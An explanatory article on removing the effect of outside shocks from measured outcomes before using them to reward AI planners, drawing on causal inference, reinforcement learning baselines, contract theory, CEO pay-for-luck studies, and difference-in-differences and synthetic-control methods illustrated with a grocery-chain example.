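# Adjusting business and research outcomes for outside shocks before using them to reward plans

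## What does a realized result say about the plan behind it?

Outcome adjustment means estimating how much of a measured result a plan caused, by subtracting an estimate of what would have happened without the plan. Economists do this when they evaluate a job-training program. Company boards do a rough version when they pay a chief executive for beating competitors rather than for a rising market. Developers of AI systems that write plans now face the same problem. The system proposes a stock order or a series of experiments, people carry it out, and weeks or years later they measure the realized outcome, such as profit or citations. Developers who want to train the system on that outcome have to decide how much of it the plan caused.

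Part of a realized result usually comes from exogenous shocks, which are events that affect the outcome but that the plan did not cause and could not affect. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen, 2018) describes a cellular network whose operator adjusts its settings to limit the number of customers with poor bandwidth. News, special events and traffic accidents change the demand on the network, and atmospheric conditions change how much each channel can carry, whatever the operator does. The paper counts a variable as exogenous if its next value depends on its present value and not on the operator's actions or the rest of the system. By that test, the price of fuel is exogenous for a regional grocer, but the number of shoppers in its stores is not, because the grocer's prices affect it.

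### The parts of an outcome

Write Y for the realized outcome. Then

Y = τ + C + e

where τ (tau) is the plan effect, C is the outcome that would have occurred anyway, and e is measurement error, for instance a miscounted stockroom or an invoice entered in the wrong week. The accounts show Y. They never show C, and better bookkeeping would not help.

*Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) defines the effect of a treatment on a unit as the unit's response under the treatment minus the same unit's response under a control condition. A unit can be a person or a plot of land; for a business plan, it is a particular region in a particular week. Nobody can observe both responses on one unit, a problem now known by Holland's name for it, the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For example, if a fourth grader spends the year on a new arithmetic program, nobody can observe the test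 score the same child would have earned that year on the standard program.

People still draw causal conclusions, and Holland distinguishes two ways of doing so. The "scientific" solution assumes that, without the treatment, the unit would have gone on behaving as it did before. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on credits the switch, because the room was dark a moment earlier. They would be less confident if the light had been flickering by itself, and business conditions constantly change by themselves. The "statistical" solution estimates an average effect by comparing units that received the treatment with others that did not. Both solutions need assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. The statistical solution is also hard to use for rewards, because it estimates an average over many units and a reward has to score a single plan.

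Reinforcement learning researchers also split results into skill and luck. In *Skill or Luck?*, Pan and Schölkopf (2024) start with two people who buy lottery tickets, one of whom wins a million dollars. Both choices of numbers had the same expected payoff, so the win was luck. To separate skill from luck precisely over longer sequences of decisions, they treat the randomness of the world as the moves of an imaginary second player, "nature". The total return is then the average return from the starting point, plus the effect of the agent's actions (skill), plus the effect of nature's moves (luck). They estimate all three from large numbers of recorded plays in small video games, which provide far more data than a company gets from carrying out one plan per region per quarter.

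### A grocery region

Suppose an AI planner proposes a restocking and pricing plan for one region of a grocery chain. Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) describes retailers that have already begun using AI to decide what to order. In TechTarget's *Vendors hawk everything AI; retailers take measured approach* (2026), the chief executive of BJ's Wholesale Club says the company is deploying AI to plan replenishment for its stores.

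Weekly profit in the region was $96,000 and then $100,000 before the plan, and $112,000 after it. Over the same period fuel prices fell, which left households with more to spend and lifted grocery sales everywhere. The $12,000 rise therefore includes whatever the plan and cheaper fuel added, plus any growth that was already under way when profit rose from $96,000 to $100,000. These effects can't be separated using the three figures alone, so the estimate needs other data, such as profits in regions that had the same cheaper fuel but no new plan.

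This example assumes that plans' true effects on weekly profit have a standard deviation of $2,000, while outside factors make weekly profit vary with a standard deviation of $15,000. Both numbers are hypothetical, but a large gap between them makes the problem hard. If a chain tries two plans in different regions, and one is truly better by $2,000 a week, the better plan will show the higher profit only about 54 times in 100, assuming the outside variation is bell-shaped and independent between the regions.

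### Credit relative to what?

The plan effect is undefined until someone specifies the alternative to the plan. Holland makes the general point that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. The grocer's plan could be compared with several alternatives, and what gets credit depends on which one is used.

"No plan" could mean freezing orders and prices where they stood. Shelves would then empty as demand rose, so almost any competent plan would look good by comparison. If the baseline is the old plan, a new plan gets credit for improving on what the region's managers were already doing, so it earns more where those managers were weak. A standard rule, such as restocking to a fixed level and pricing at a fixed markup, gives every region the same baseline, though nobody may ever have used that rule.

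Changing the alternative shifts the plan effects of rival plans in the same region and week by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. Across regions, the ranking can change. Suppose plan A beats the old plan by 3 in a region where the old plan trails the standard rule by 4, and plan B beats the old plan by 1 in a region where the old plan matches the rule. Plan A ranks first when each plan is compared with its region's old plan (3 to 1), but plan B ranks first when both are compared with the rule (1 to −1). In the grocery example, the alternative is the old plan, meaning the region keeps the ordering and pricing it used before.

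By default, reinforcement learning compares an action with the average of what the current model would have done in that situation. Pan and Schölkopf read this comparison, called the "advantage", as the action's causal effect. As a planner improves during training, its plans are therefore judged against a higher standard.

### Random noise and residual confounding

Since C is out of reach, an analyst puts an estimate in its place, the counterfactual baseline, and subtracts that. The result is the adjusted outcome:

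adjusted outcome = Y − Ĉ = τ + (C − Ĉ) + e

where Ĉ is the baseline. The adjusted outcome misses the plan effect by the error in the baseline plus the measurement error. How much harm this does depends less on the size of the miss than on whether it has anything to do with which plan the company chose.

Unusual weather is as likely to hit a good plan as a bad one. For example, a snowstorm might keep shoppers at home in the week the plan goes live. This adds random noise to the result, which shrinks when independent outcomes are averaged. If one outcome has a standard deviation of 15, the average of n independent outcomes has a standard deviation of 15/√n, so averaging about 56 outcomes brings it down to 2, the size of the differences between plans. Fifty-six stores hit by the same snowstorm are not independent, so they count as something closer to a single outcome.

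Suppose head office approves bold plans mostly in boom quarters, when there is money to risk, and cautious ones mostly in slumps, so that 80 percent of bold plans but only 30 percent of cautious plans run during a boom. If a boom adds 10 to weekly profit and the baseline omits it, bold plans will look better by 5 on average even when the two kinds are equally good. This error is called residual confounding because it remains after the adjustment and is related to which plan was chosen. Ten thousand more outcomes from the same company would only make the estimate of this false 5 more precise. To remove the error, the company would have to measure the boom and include it in the baseline, or break the link between booms and plan choice, for instance by tossing a coin to decide which plans go ahead.

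The same event can be either noise or a source of confounding. A drop in fuel prices is noise if the launch date didn't depend on fuel prices, but it becomes a source of confounding if managers wait for cheap fuel before they launch the plans they like best.

### How reinforcement learning uses a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model (the policy) produces an output, the output receives a score (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. For an AI planner, the output is the text of the plan.

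Most training of language models by this route uses a policy gradient. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces it to a product of two quantities. The first is the direction to adjust each of the model's weights so that this particular output becomes more likely. The second is a number for how good the output was. A positive number moves the weights in that direction, a negative number moves them the opposite way, and a larger magnitude moves them further. The update does not depend on why the number was high, so if cheap fuel supplied most of the grocery region's gain, it still makes every choice in the plan more likely, including the poor ones.

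These accidents can cancel over many plans, because training is meant to raise the expected reward and each update only estimates the right direction from a sample. Those estimates can be poor, however. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the raw reward can fluctuate widely, which makes updates noisy and training unstable. The usual remedy is to subtract the reward the model would be expected to earn on that task, so that only better-than-usual outputs gain probability. Researchers also call this expected reward a baseline, but it differs from the counterfactual baseline because it estimates what the planner usually earns on the task and need not contain any information about this quarter's fuel prices.

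A popular method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to the same prompt and uses the group's average reward as the baseline for each answer. This works well for a mathematics problem, where a program can check eight answers in a moment. But the grocery region can carry out only one plan in a given week. This is a practical case of Holland's problem, since the other seven plans never produce a profit figure to compare with. Dietterich and colleagues note that a learner needs many trials to average away the part of the reward that its actions did not influence.

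### Process scores and hybrid rewards

An evaluator can still read all eight plans and give each a process score, a rating of the plan and its reasoning based on what was known at the time. The evaluator usually uses a rubric, a list of criteria that a good plan should meet. For the grocer, the criteria might be that the plan allows for suppliers' delivery times and for food that will spoil. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form of a rubric score as a weighted sum of the scores for each criterion.

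This approach has gone furthest in research planning, because carrying out a research plan is slow and expensive. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used language models to extract research goals from published papers, with ten rubric items for each goal. A frozen copy of the starting model graded new plans, counting an item as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as giving a specific solution and overlooking no flaws. The fraction of satisfied items was the main part of the reward. Machine-learning experts preferred the trained model's plans for 70 percent of the goals. The experts judged the plans without seeing them carried out, so this figure measures how good the plans looked, not how the experiments would have turned out.

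Such rubrics also reflect some hindsight. Goel and colleagues drew theirs from finished papers, though they told the extracting model to leave out specific results that no planner could predict. *PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) takes the research question from a paper's goal and background and the criteria from its method and experiments. This keeps the question from revealing the criteria, but it rewards a planner for matching what one team happened to do. A strict process score would credit a sound plan that the paper's team never considered.

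A process score can distinguish careful work from luck, which is easiest to see in software. *Orchard* (2026) trains a coding agent whose outcome reward depends on whether its fix passes a hidden set of tests, so a lucky fix that passes earns the same reward as a careful one. The developers therefore had a language model grade the whole record of the agent's work on seven dimensions, mostly about how well the agent checked its own fix. They told the model to score the process as independently as possible of whether the hidden tests passed.

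A hybrid reward combines the two kinds of score:

R = wO + (1 − w)P

The reward is R = wO + (1 − w)P, where O is the outcome component, P is the process score from the rubric, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. At w = 1 the planner learns only from outcomes, and at w = 0 only from the rubric. The weight reflects the relative influence of O and P only if they are on a common scale. If O is profit in thousands of dollars with a standard deviation of 15, and P runs from 0 to 1, then at w = 0.5 profit accounts for nearly all the variation in the reward and the rubric has almost no effect.

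In *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning*, Lee, Yates and colleagues (2026) trained a system to judge whether a gene causes a disease. Their hybrid reward gives equal weight to an outcome component and a process component, each ranging from −4 to 4. The process component checks whether the system consulted the right specialist sub-agents about the right articles. Training on outcomes alone gave an accuracy of 0.732 and a process score (F1, where 1 is a perfect match) of 0.392. The hybrid reward raised accuracy slightly, to 0.750, and the process score much more, to 0.520.

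Mixing process and outcome rewards does not always help. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a small model on grade-school mathematics and reached 63.7 percent accuracy with process rewards alone and 53.8 percent with outcome rewards alone. A hybrid with w = 0.9 reached 49.3 percent, worse than either. But in both experiments, the outcome component compared the model's answer with a known correct one. Outside shocks such as fuel price changes could not affect that comparison, so neither result settles what w should be when O is a region's weekly profit.

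## Should luck be removed from the reward at all?

Economists have long studied this question as it applies to pay. An employer (the "principal") hires a manager (the "agent") but can't watch the manager's decisions. The employer sees only a result, such as profit, which depends on both those decisions and luck. If pay follows the result, the manager carries risks unrelated to those decisions, and a manager who dislikes risk will want extra pay for carrying them.

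### The informativeness principle

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, worked out which information belongs in the contract. A simple version of the model appears in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016). The agent chooses high or low effort, and the employer wants high effort. The best pay s for a result Y satisfies

1/u′(s(Y)) = λ + μ[1 − f_L(Y)/f_H(Y)]

where u′ is the value to the agent of one more dollar, λ and μ are positive constants, and f_L(Y) and f_H(Y) are the probability densities of the result under low and high effort. An extra dollar is worth less to an agent who already has more, so the left side rises with pay. The formula therefore sets high pay for results that are much likelier under high effort, and low pay for results that are likelier under low effort.

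Now let the employer also observe a signal z, such as the price of fuel. Using z improves the contract unless, for every action a,

f(Y, z | a) = g(Y | a) · h(z | Y)

The left side is the joint density of the result Y and the signal z. The right side splits it into the density of the result given the action and the density of the signal given the result. When this split is possible, anyone who knows Y learns nothing more about the action from z. Under the informativeness principle, a signal belongs in the contract if and only if it adds information about the action beyond what the result already gives.

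A signal can be useful for setting a reward even if the agent doesn't control it. Nobody at the grocery chain controls the price of fuel, but a $12,000 rise in weekly profit is weaker evidence for the plan if fuel has just become cheaper. In Holmström's own example, a repairman looks after a machine that can also break down because of a part outside his care. For the same running time, the best contract pays him more if that part was the one that failed. In car insurance, the size of the damage is a useless signal if careful driving makes accidents rarer but no less severe. It adds no information about the driver's care beyond the fact that an accident happened, so a risk-neutral insurer should charge a fixed deductible.

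Holmström proved that any informative signal, however noisy, has some value if it costs nothing to collect and use. Noisier signals should get less weight, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) points out in its account of his work.

### Comparing agents who face the same shock

Often nobody can measure the shock directly, but other people's results contain traces of it. Suppose agent i produces

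Y_i = a_i + η + ε_i

where a_i is the agent's contribution, η (eta) is a shock common to all the agents, and ε_i is luck that affects only this agent. Holmström showed in 1982 that pay can then rest on two numbers, the agent's own output and the average output of the group. Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, explain why: the average holds all the information that the outputs contain about the common shock, whether the shock adds to output or multiplies it. Economists call this relative performance evaluation.

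The comparison is useful only because it reveals the shock. Subtracting the average of n other agents removes η but brings in their private luck, so the variance of the error changes from

Var(η) + Var(ε) to Var(ε)(1 + 1/n)

Subtracting the peer average reduces noise when the variance of the common shock, Var(η), is larger than Var(ε)/n, the variance of individual luck divided by the number of peers. Suppose the $15,000 standard deviation of outside factors in the grocery example comes from a shock common to all regions with a standard deviation of $12,000 and independent regional luck with a standard deviation of $9,000. Subtracting the average of nine other regions then cuts the standard deviation to about $9,500. If the whole $15,000 were regional luck, the same subtraction would raise it to about $15,800. Green and Stokey similarly prove that, without a common shock, a contest that pays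 by rank adds noise and does worse than paying each agent on individual output.

Accountants' "controllability principle" holds that pay should depend only on what the agent controls. Comparing an agent with others seems to violate this principle, since no agent controls the others' output. Holmström replies that the agent's own result already depends on outside factors, so anything correlated with those factors can help filter them out.

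### Why subtracting luck leaves the best plan unchanged

These results assume a risk-averse agent, who must be paid more when rewards are risky. A training algorithm does not need this extra pay, so the economists' reason for removing luck does not carry over directly. In training, luck is a problem because it increases the number of outcomes needed to learn anything.

Let π(a) be the probability that the planner proposes plan a in a given situation. The direction that makes plan a more likely is then ∇ log π(a), which the policy gradient multiplies by the reward Y. Now subtract from the reward a baseline b, which may vary with fuel prices or the weather but does not depend on which plan the planner proposes. The expected update changes by

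E[b ∇ log π(a)] = E[b] · Σ π(a) ∇ log π(a) = E[b] · Σ ∇π(a) = E[b] · ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because b and a are independent. The second uses the identity π(a) ∇ log π(a) = ∇π(a). The last holds because the probabilities of all the plans add up to 1 whatever the weights are. On average, then, the planner learns the same thing with or without the subtraction.

The noise does change. Take one weight and write S for its part of ∇ log π(a). Let Y = τ + C as before, leaving out measurement error, and measure C from its average. Then

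Var(Y·S) = Var(τ·S) + Var(C) · E[S²]

A baseline Ĉ replaces Var(C) with the variance of its error, C − Ĉ, so it helps whenever it predicts C better than the long-run average does. If the baseline is perfect, the last term disappears.

Suppose the planner is equally likely to propose either of two plans, one of which is better by $2,000 a week, and that training already subtracts the average reward. If a single weight sets the odds between the plans, S is +½ for one plan and −½ for the other. In thousands of dollars, the expected update is 0.5, while luck with a standard deviation of 15 gives each update a standard deviation of 7.5. Averaging over 225 independent outcomes reduces the standard error of the average update to 0.5, the size of the expected update. With the nine-region comparison, this takes 90 outcomes.

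### Splitting the decision problem in two

A plan that runs for months involves many decisions, and each one affects the situation in which the planner makes the next. Dietterich and colleagues extend the argument to this case. They divide the state of the world into an exogenous part x, such as the weather, and an endogenous part e, such as the stock on the shelves. Primes mark the next period:

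P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a)

They also assume that the reward is a sum of two terms:

r = r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a)

Under these assumptions, the highest total reward the planner can expect is also a sum, V_exo(x) + V_end(e, x). No decision can change V_exo, so any policy that is best for the endogenous reward alone is also best for the whole problem. A developer can therefore train on r_end and ignore r_exo.

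The weather x still appears in r_end. A planner trained this way still receives the forecast and gets more reward by acting on it. It needs the forecast because exogenous variables can affect the endogenous ones in the next period, as *Reward-Relevance-Filtered Linear Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. For example, a hot week leaves the drinks shelves empty.

Removing the exogenous reward does not always reduce noise. Write B_exo and B_end for the two rewards added up over the whole period. Dietterich and colleagues show that removal lowers the variance only if

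Var(B_exo) > −2 Cov(B_exo, B_end)

Removing luck from the reward can make it vary more when a plan works as a strong hedge. Suppose good times add 10 to profit whatever the planner does, bad times subtract 10, and a plan built around cheap staples loses 8 in good times and gains 8 in bad ones. Total profit then moves by only 2 in either direction, but the reward moves by 8 once luck is removed. The best policy is the same, but the planner needs more outcomes to find it. In experiments, removing luck produced large speedups on some problems and none on others.

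### Skill at handling shocks

The argument for leaving some luck in the reward is that good planners prepare for shocks. They may foresee a shock, limit their exposure to it or respond well once it arrives. Holmström warns against fully filtering oil prices out of oil executives' pay, because this would distort investment and other critical decisions. An executive whose pay doesn't depend on the oil price has little reason to consider it before drilling a well.

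Filtering can remove credit for this skill, depending on whether the baseline uses exposure under the old plan or the new one. Suppose forecasters predict a heatwave, and the planner orders extra cold drinks and salads. The heatwave would have added $4,000 to the region's weekly profit under the old plan, and it adds $7,000 under the new one. If the analyst subtracts $4,000, the planner keeps $3,000 of credit for acting on the forecast, but if the analyst subtracts all $7,000 on the grounds that the heatwave caused it, the planner gets no credit.

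Let z be the size of the shock, h the new plan's exposure to it and h₀ the old plan's exposure. Subtracting h₀z leaves (h − h₀)z in the reward, while subtracting hz removes the shock's effect entirely. But hz depends on the new plan, which breaks the independence that the proof needs. An analyst can subtract hz by mistake, for instance by fitting a line between each planner's profits and the temperature and counting only what is left over as skill.

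The term (h − h₀)z contains luck as well as foresight. A planner that orders extra salads every week will be rewarded for it in a hot week, even though it predicted nothing. Suppose one week in five is hot, and the extra salads earn $3,000 in a hot week and lose $1,000 as waste in any other. Ordering them every week then loses an average of $200 a week. If forecasts of a hot week are right 70 percent of the time, ordering them only on those forecasts gains an average of $1,800 per order. Given enough outcomes, training on the partly filtered reward will favor the planner that uses the forecast.

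Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb also object to removing luck. In their model of pay, making performance less volatile can weaken the incentive to work hard, and the gains from a more precise measure can shrink towards zero, which could justify paying for luck. This argument has less force in training, where the reward doesn't have to overcome the planner's reluctance to work.

### Targets, caps and multiplied shocks

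The proof covers a reward that is the outcome minus a baseline. Developers often transform outcomes first, in which case removing luck can change which plan earns the highest reward.

Removing luck can make training favor the worse plan when the reward depends on hitting a target. Suppose the reward is 1 if weekly profit rises by more than $10,000 and 0 otherwise. A steady plan adds $2,000 every week. A gamble adds $12,000 in three weeks out of ten and loses $3,000 in the other seven, for a lower average gain of $1,500. Luck adds or subtracts $9,000 with equal probability. With luck left in, the steady plan hits the target 50 percent of the time and the gamble hits it 15 percent of the time. With luck removed, the steady plan never hits the target and the gamble hits it 30 percent of the time.

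When rewards are capped, removing luck can instead correct the ranking of plans. Suppose luck adds $10,000 in good weeks and subtracts $10,000 in bad ones, the two are equally common, and the developer clips rewards to stay between −$10,000 and $10,000. A plan that adds $4,000 every week has an average clipped reward of $2,000. A plan that adds $10,000 in good weeks and nothing in bad ones is better, with an average gain of $5,000, but its average clipped reward is zero because luck alone already brings the reward to the cap in good weeks. If the analyst subtracts the luck before clipping, the average rewards become $4,000 and $5,000.

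Some shocks multiply a plan's effect. Suppose good weather brings 15,000 visitors a week to a seaside region and bad weather brings 5,000, with equal probability. Plan A earns an extra 20 cents per visitor in good weather only, and plan B earns an extra 30 cents per visitor in bad weather only. Plan A is worth $1,500 a week on average and plan B $750. Dividing profit by the number of visitors to adjust for the weather wrongly ranks plan B first, at an average of 15 cents per visitor to plan A's 10. Subtracting what the old plan would have earned in the same weather ranks them correctly, but it leaves some luck in the result, because a plan that works only in good weather will still look better after a sunny month.

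### How boards treat luck

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, tested whether company boards remove luck from chief executives' pay. They modeled a firm's performance as p = a + δo + u, where a is the chief executive's contribution, o is luck that shareholders can observe, δ is the effect of that luck, and u is luck that shareholders can't observe. The best contract in the model pays on p − δo. Bertrand and Mullainathan therefore predicted each firm's performance from luck alone and checked whether pay followed the prediction, which it would not do if boards filtered out observable luck.

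They measured luck in three ways. The first was the price of crude oil, for the largest American oil companies between 1977 and 1994. The other two, for large corporations between 1984 and 1991, were the average performance of the other firms in the industry and exchange-rate movements that affect the industry's foreign competition. The table gives the percentage rise in a chief executive's total pay.

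| Measure of luck | Accounting return up 1 point: any cause | Accounting return up 1 point: luck | Shareholder wealth up 1%: any cause | Shareholder wealth up 1%: luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil price | 0.82 | 2.15 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Exchange rates | 2.36 | 4.39 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| Industry average | 2.07 | 4.00 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The estimates for luck are much less precise than the others, so the larger figures do not show that boards prefer luck. The 0.29 in the last row is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the other five figures are. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that pay responds to a lucky dollar about as much as to any other. The industry average is the weakest of the three measures of luck, because a chief executive may be able to influence competitors' results.

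Boards might have good reasons to reward luck. For example, they may want executives to forecast oil prices. Bertrand and Mullainathan agree that an executive who foresaw an oil shock deserves a reward, but their test measures how pay changes at the average firm, where an executive who responded exactly as every other oil executive did still got the raise. Boards may also have to match better outside offers when an industry booms, though the data on executive turnover did not support this explanation.

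They then compared firms by how closely shareholders monitored the chief executive. Each additional board member with at least 5 percent of the shares was associated with 33 percent less pay for luck when they measured performance by accounting returns, and 23 percent less, which was not statistically significant, when they used shareholder wealth. Pay for performance in general barely changed. If paying for luck were good practice, closely monitored firms should do it at least as much as others. However, the comparison is observational, and firms with large shareholders may differ in other ways.

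Some researchers also claim that boards reward good luck but excuse bad luck. Bertrand and Mullainathan saw a hint of this in the oil industry, where average pay rose while the oil price fell in five of seventeen years, but never fell while the price rose. Garvey and Milbourn (2006) reported that an extra $1,000 of company value due to luck raised pay by 79 cents, while a loss of $1,000 due to luck cut it by only 60 cents.

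Daniel, Li and Naveen (2020), in *Symmetry in Pay for Luck*, tested whether this asymmetry depends on how researchers set up the analysis. They counted at least 17 choices, such as which firms make up an industry and how to treat extreme values, which together allow nearly 3.5 million versions of the test. They ran 205 versions and found significant asymmetry in fewer than 2 percent. They reproduced the asymmetry with Garvey and Milbourn's method, at 40 cents for good luck and 36 for bad, but it disappeared in data from 2002 to 2014. The result was also sensitive to a few giant companies. Dropping the largest 1 percent of firms each year made the estimate too imprecise to be significant, and dropping the largest 5 percent reversed its sign.

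Daniel and colleagues still found that executives were paid for luck. Each extra percentage point of stock return due to luck raised average pay by about $13,000. Their main method estimates how closely each executive's firm follows its industry and the market, and counts all of that movement as luck. This includes exposure the executive may have chosen on purpose, which is the problem with subtracting hz. The evidence that pay follows luck is much stronger than the evidence that boards excuse bad luck.

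Developers should avoid adjusting only for bad luck, whether or not boards do it. Suppose a team adjusts for shocks only after bad quarters, when someone complains that the result was unfair. If a shock is equally likely to add or subtract $10,000 per unit of exposure, the planner's reward includes the gains but not the losses, so each unit of exposure raises the average reward by $5,000. Training would then teach the planner to take as much exposure as possible.

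### Deciding which shocks to filter

For each shock, a developer can ask whether the amount to be subtracted would have been the same if the planner had proposed a different plan. If so, subtracting it cannot change what the planner learns on average. If not, the developer should look for a part of the shock's effect that doesn't depend on which plan the planner proposed, which is usually the effect the shock would have had under the alternative plan.

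| Event in the grocery region | Can the plan change the event? | Can the plan change its effect on profit? | Amount to subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in property tax on the stores | No | No | The whole increase |
| Heatwave | No | Yes, through the stock ordered | What it would have added under the old plan |
| Rival cuts prices in response to the plan | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

An amount that passes the test is worth subtracting only if doing so also reduces noise. The developer can check this by comparing the variance of past outcomes with and without the subtraction. The developer should subtract the amount before applying any cap, and the cap should be wide enough that ordinary plan effects rarely reach it. Pass-or-fail targets are best avoided because they can favor gambles even after a perfect adjustment.

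## How do comparison units show what would have happened without the plan?

When nobody can measure a shock directly, economists can use profits in regions that kept the old plan to estimate what would have happened without the new one, because those profits reflect the shocks those regions shared with the region that changed. There are several ways to make this estimate, which differ mainly in how much weight they give each comparison region.

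Suppose the chain has three regions, A, B and C, that kept the old plan throughout. Weekly profits, in thousands of dollars, were:

| Region | First week | Second week | After the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plan | 96 | 100 | 112 |
| A | 88 | 90 | 98 |
| B | 104 | 110 | 121 |
| C | 40 | 40 | 41 |

### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences compares changes. Profit in the region with the new plan rose by 12, from 100 to 112. Over the same period it rose by 8 in region A, 11 in B and 1 in C, an average of 6.67. The estimated plan effect is the difference between the two changes, 12 − 6.67 = 5.33, or about $5,330 a week. In general,

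effect = (Y₁,after − Y₁,before) − (1/J) Σⱼ (Yⱼ,after − Yⱼ,before)

where region 1 has the new plan and j runs over the J comparison regions.

Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2025), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, trace difference-in-differences to the 1840s and call it the most common research design for estimating causal effects in the social sciences. It improves on two simpler comparisons. A before-and-after comparison gives an effect of 12, which is correct only if nothing else changed. Comparing the regions after the launch gives an effect of 112 − 86.67 = 25.33, which is correct only if the region with the plan would otherwise have earned the average of the other three. But that region was already earning 20 more than that average before the plan. Difference-in-differences allows regions to earn different amounts and profits to change over time.

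In exchange, it needs the parallel-trends assumption. Write Y(0) for the profit a region would earn under the old plan. The assumption is that

E[Y(0)after − Y(0)before | new plan] = E[Y(0)after − Y(0)before | old plan]

The parallel trends assumption is that, without the new plan, the region's profit would have changed by the same amount as the comparison regions' profits did on average. This can hold even when hidden differences affect who gets the treatment (*What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*, 2025). For example, if head office gives new plans to its richest regions, their permanent advantage is present both before and after the launch, so it cancels out of the change in profit. But if head office chooses regions that were about to grow anyway, the estimate credits that growth to the plan.

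Baker and colleagues also assume that the treatment has no effect before it starts. A grocer could easily violate this assumption by spending $3,000 in the second week to clear shelves for the new stock. The region would then earn $100,000 that week instead of $103,000, and the lower baseline would make the estimated effect $3,000 too high.

The estimate also depends on whether the team compares growth in dollars or in percentages. Trends that are parallel on one scale are usually not parallel on the other, so the team has to decide which assumption is more believable. Profits in A, B and C grew by 8.9, 10 and 2.5 percent, an average of 7.1 percent. Growth at that rate would have taken the region from 100 to 107.1, which leaves an estimated effect of 4.9. Region C grew least on either scale, so its small size doesn't fully explain why it moved differently.

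Analysts often check whether the regions moved together before the launch, and here they did not. Between the first and second weeks, profit rose by 4 in the region that later got the plan and by an average of 2.67 in the others. If that region had kept pulling ahead at the same pace, 1.33 of the estimated 5.33 would have happened without the plan. Even if the regions had moved together before the launch, that would not prove they would have continued to do so without the plan. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) notes that no data can test this assumption when all treated units start treatment at the same time.

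Another choice is how much history to use for "before". Suppose the regional luck in the earlier example, which has a standard deviation of $9,000, is independent from week to week. With three comparison regions and a single week before the launch, that luck gives the estimate a standard deviation of about $14,700, only slightly less than the $15,000 of outside variation in the raw profits. Averaging over 52 earlier weeks reduces it to about $10,500. But older weeks help only if the regions' usual differences in profit have stayed the same. In the grocery data, using the average of both earlier weeks raises the estimate from 5.33 to 6, because the region was already growing faster than the others.

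When a chain launches plans in different regions at different times, a region still responding to an earlier plan can distort the comparison. Suppose region D adopted a new plan last month, and the plan's effect is still growing by $3,000 a week. If an analyst uses D as a comparison region this week, the calculation subtracts that $3,000 from the estimated effect of this week's plan. Baker and colleagues warn that standard regressions can make such comparisons without the analyst noticing, and can even get the sign of the effect wrong. They recommend estimating each launch's effect separately against regions whose treatment hasn't changed, then averaging the results.

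### Synthetic control

Difference-in-differences gives region C a third of the weight, although C earns less than half as much as the region with the plan and its earnings barely change from week to week. Abadie and Gardeazabal proposed a different approach in 2003. To estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque economy, they built a "synthetic" Basque Country as a weighted average of other Spanish regions.

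In its simplest form, described by Ferman and Pinto (2021) in *Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit*, the method chooses weights w to minimize the squared gap between the treated region and the weighted average over all periods t before the treatment:

minimize Σₜ (Y₁ₜ − Σⱼ wⱼYⱼₜ)², subject to wⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ wⱼ = 1

Applying the same weights to the comparison regions' post-launch profits gives the baseline. Because the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the baseline lies between the lowest and highest profits among those regions. These constraints also make it possible to find weights when the history covers few periods relative to the number of comparison regions.

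In the grocery data, an exact match to both earlier weeks requires

88w_A + 104w_B + 40w_C = 96

90w_A + 110w_B + 40w_C = 100

w_A + w_B + w_C = 1

The only solution is 0.5, 0.5 and 0. After the launch, the baseline is 0.5 × 98 + 0.5 × 121 = 109.5, and the effect is 112 − 109.5 = 2.5. That is less than half the 5.33 from difference-in-differences.

The whole gap between the two estimates comes from region C, since difference-in-differences using only A and B also gives 12 − 9.5 = 2.5. The choice between them therefore depends on whether C shows what the region with the plan would have done without it. C's profit stayed flat in the second week while that region's rose by 4, which suggests that C is less exposed to whatever was lifting profits elsewhere. That favors the lower estimate, but the case for it is weak, because three weights that sum to one contain two free numbers, which can often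 match two weeks of profits exactly even if the regions have nothing in common.

Sometimes no weighted average of the comparison units comes close to the region's earlier results. If the region had earned 130 before the plan, for example, no weighted average of A, B and C could have reached it. Doudchenko and Imbens (2016), in *Balancing, Regression, Difference-In-Differences and Synthetic Control Methods*, proposed allowing negative weights and, as in difference-in-differences, a permanent gap between the region and its synthetic version. However, more sets of weights then fit the data. With a permanent gap allowed, the weights in the grocery example only have to match the rise of 4 between the first two weeks. Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 match it, and so do weights of 0, ⅔ and ⅓. If the analyst measures the gap over both earlier weeks, the first set gives an effect of 2.5 and the second gives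 4.33.

### Combining the two

*Synthetic Difference in Differences* (2018) combines the two methods by weighting both regions and periods:

effect = (Y₁,after − Σₜ λₜY₁ₜ) − Σⱼ wⱼ(Yⱼ,after − Σₜ λₜYⱼₜ)

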